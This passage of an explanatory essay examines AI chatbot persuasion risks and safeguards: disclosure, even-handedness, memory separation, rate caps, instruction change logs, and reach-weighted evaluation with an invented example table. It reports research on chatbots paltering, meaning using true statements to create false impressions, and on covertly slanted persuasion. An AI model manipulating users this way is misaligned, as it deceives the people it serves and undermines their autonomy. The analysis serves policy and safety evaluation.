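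chance that the rumor is true = 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80%

Each of the four statements would pass a fact-check, but the listener has mistaken them for a fair sample of the evidence.

Costello and colleagues found signs of this in their second experiment, where promoting a theory still raised belief by 11.5 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. They call the practice "paltering," which means using true statements to create a false impression.

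A rule stricter than accuracy would require the model to mention the strongest evidence against its conclusion. Similarly, OpenAI says it designs ChatGPT not to conceal relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge users in one direction. To enforce such a rule, someone has to judge which facts are relevant and how much weight they deserve. This is fairly easy for a question like whether the moon landing was faked, and much harder for one like whether to raise the minimum wage. A provider that decides what counts as a fair summary of a debate like the one over the minimum wage gains some of the influence the rule was meant to limit.

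### Design choices and the risks they address

A provider could have its chatbot tell users whenever it has been assigned a side. This would address covert persuasion and give users a reason to ask what the chatbot has left out. It may not make the chatbot much less persuasive, since one open conversation about basic income still moved a hypothetical vote by 21 percentage points. Disclosure also can't reveal a slant that nobody assigned.

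Answering political questions even-handedly addresses the risk that comes from reach, because it reduces a slant that would otherwise be repeated across millions of conversations. A tester can check for slant by asking a model for the best case for a policy and the best case against it, then comparing the length, evidence and number of warnings in each. But equal treatment is a poor goal when the evidence strongly favors one side, because it would give a false conspiracy theory as much support as its refutation.

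Limiting what a chatbot remembers about a user makes targeting harder and may also limit the influence that comes from long familiarity. A chatbot that forgets each conversation can't use fears someone revealed months ago, but it can still respond to whatever they mention today. Forgetting would also make a coaching chatbot much less useful, because it needs to know what its user has already tried. A provider could instead separate memories by purpose, so that a coaching chatbot remembers a user's failed attempts to quit smoking but the company's general chatbot can't use them in a conversation about tobacco taxes.

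Letting the user set and revoke the goal is an important safeguard for a one-user system such as an AI coach. The coach could display the goal in the user's own words, ask every month whether it still applies, and stop as soon as the user says so. Some limits should hold whatever the goal is, because a person developing an eating disorder may keep renewing a goal to lose weight. User control also does little about correlated influence, because ten thousand coaches could each follow their own user's goal and all recommend the same unproven treatment.

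A cap on the length or rate of an AI's claims limits how much each conversation persuades. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to roughly human length and speed, its persuasive effect fell by about 30%, to the level of coached champion debaters. But an operator could make up for that loss by holding about 42% more conversations, which is easy for software that can talk to thousands of people at once. A cap would also frustrate people who want a long, detailed answer, so it would make more sense for a campaign's chatbot than for a general assistant.

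One edit to a provider's instructions could alter millions of conversations, a danger that logging changes addresses. The log could record the old and new wording, who approved the change, when it took effect and which services it covered. Outsiders would then know when to test the chatbot again. In the Model Spec, OpenAI promises further transparency when it significantly adapts its models' behavior, for instance through system messages, but that promise is weaker than a log that an auditor can check against the running system.

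A log could also help with corrections. A provider that discovered an unauthorized instruction could see when it had been active and contact the users whose conversations it had affected. The log would not show slants introduced through training, so the provider would also need to record new versions of the model.

### Evaluations that take account of reach

A company could combine these concerns by estimating two totals before it releases or changes a system:

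net people shifted = people who have a relevant conversation × average effect, with shifts in opposite directions subtracted

people severely harmed = users at high risk × share who get a harmful reply × chance that the reply causes severe harm

The first total accounts for effect per exposure, reach and whether the conversations push users in the same direction. The second covers only the users most likely to be harmed. The company should report them separately, because there is no agreed way to weigh votes against injuries.

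The systems in this table are invented.

| System | People who have a relevant conversation | Average effect on each, in percentage points | Net people shifted | People severely harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign's chatbot | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A general chatbot that favors one side | 5 million | 0.2 | 10,000 | 0 |
| A general chatbot that pushes half its users each way | 5 million | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
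| A companion app | 1,000 users in crisis | No political effect | 0 | 10 |

The calculation for the companion app assumes that 5% of users in crisis get a harmful reply and that one in five of those replies causes severe harm. A test of persuasiveness alone would rank the campaign's chatbot as the most dangerous, because its effect is 50 times that of the general chatbot. But the general chatbot that favors one side shifts ten times as many people as the campaign's. The version of the general chatbot that pushes people in both directions has no net effect on a vote, but it could still drive two groups apart.

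Each term needs its own test. Companies can estimate reach from their records, for example by calculating the share of users who ask about voting during a campaign. They can measure correlation by comparing the chatbot's answers across accounts and with answers from rival companies' models.

The effect per exposure is harder to measure, because an experiment would need about 2 million people to reliably detect a shift of 0.2 percentage points. Evaluators could instead measure the slant in the chatbot's text and compare it with a stronger slant whose effect on people is known. This assumes that half the slant has half the effect, which researchers would have to check.

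Averages also hide large differences between people. Costello and colleagues estimated how far apart people would end up depending on whether the chatbot argued for or against their theory. The gap was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable. People who trusted AI more were easier to move, and frequent users were harder to move. Even the most movable quarter is far too broad a group to reveal harm to 1 user in 100,000, so evaluators would also need to simulate users in crisis and have experts review the replies.

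A company should repeat the evaluation when it reaches a larger audience, changes the chatbot's instructions or adds a feature such as long-term memory. Any of these can raise the risk without making the underlying model more capable.

### Open models and the limits of restraint

The usual objection to restraint by one company is that anyone can download an open model, remove its safeguards and use it to persuade. If OpenAI bars someone from running a campaign chatbot, they can build one with another company's model. Google's framework says more generally that the social value of some precautions is "significantly reduced" unless the whole industry adopts them.

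Both companies' rules allow for this. When Google decides whether a risky model is acceptable, it considers what similar models are already available. OpenAI says it may lower its safeguards against a tracked risk if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. It would have to announce the change, find that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. This procedure doesn't apply to persuasion because OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion in the framework.

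But anyone who uses an open model to persuade people still has to reach them. The Wisconsin campaign had to text more than 100 people for each reply, whereas users of popular chatbots start the conversations themselves. A few companies control those chatbots. If these companies keep their chatbots even-handed and protect users in crisis, they reduce the risk in a very large number of conversations, whatever others do with open models.

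Restraint by a few large services does much less to stop persuaders who can find people on their own. A campaign with a list of phone numbers does not need ChatGPT's audience, and neither does a network of fake accounts posting where people already talk. A fraudster may need only a few dozen victims, and can talk to all of them using an open model running on a single computer.
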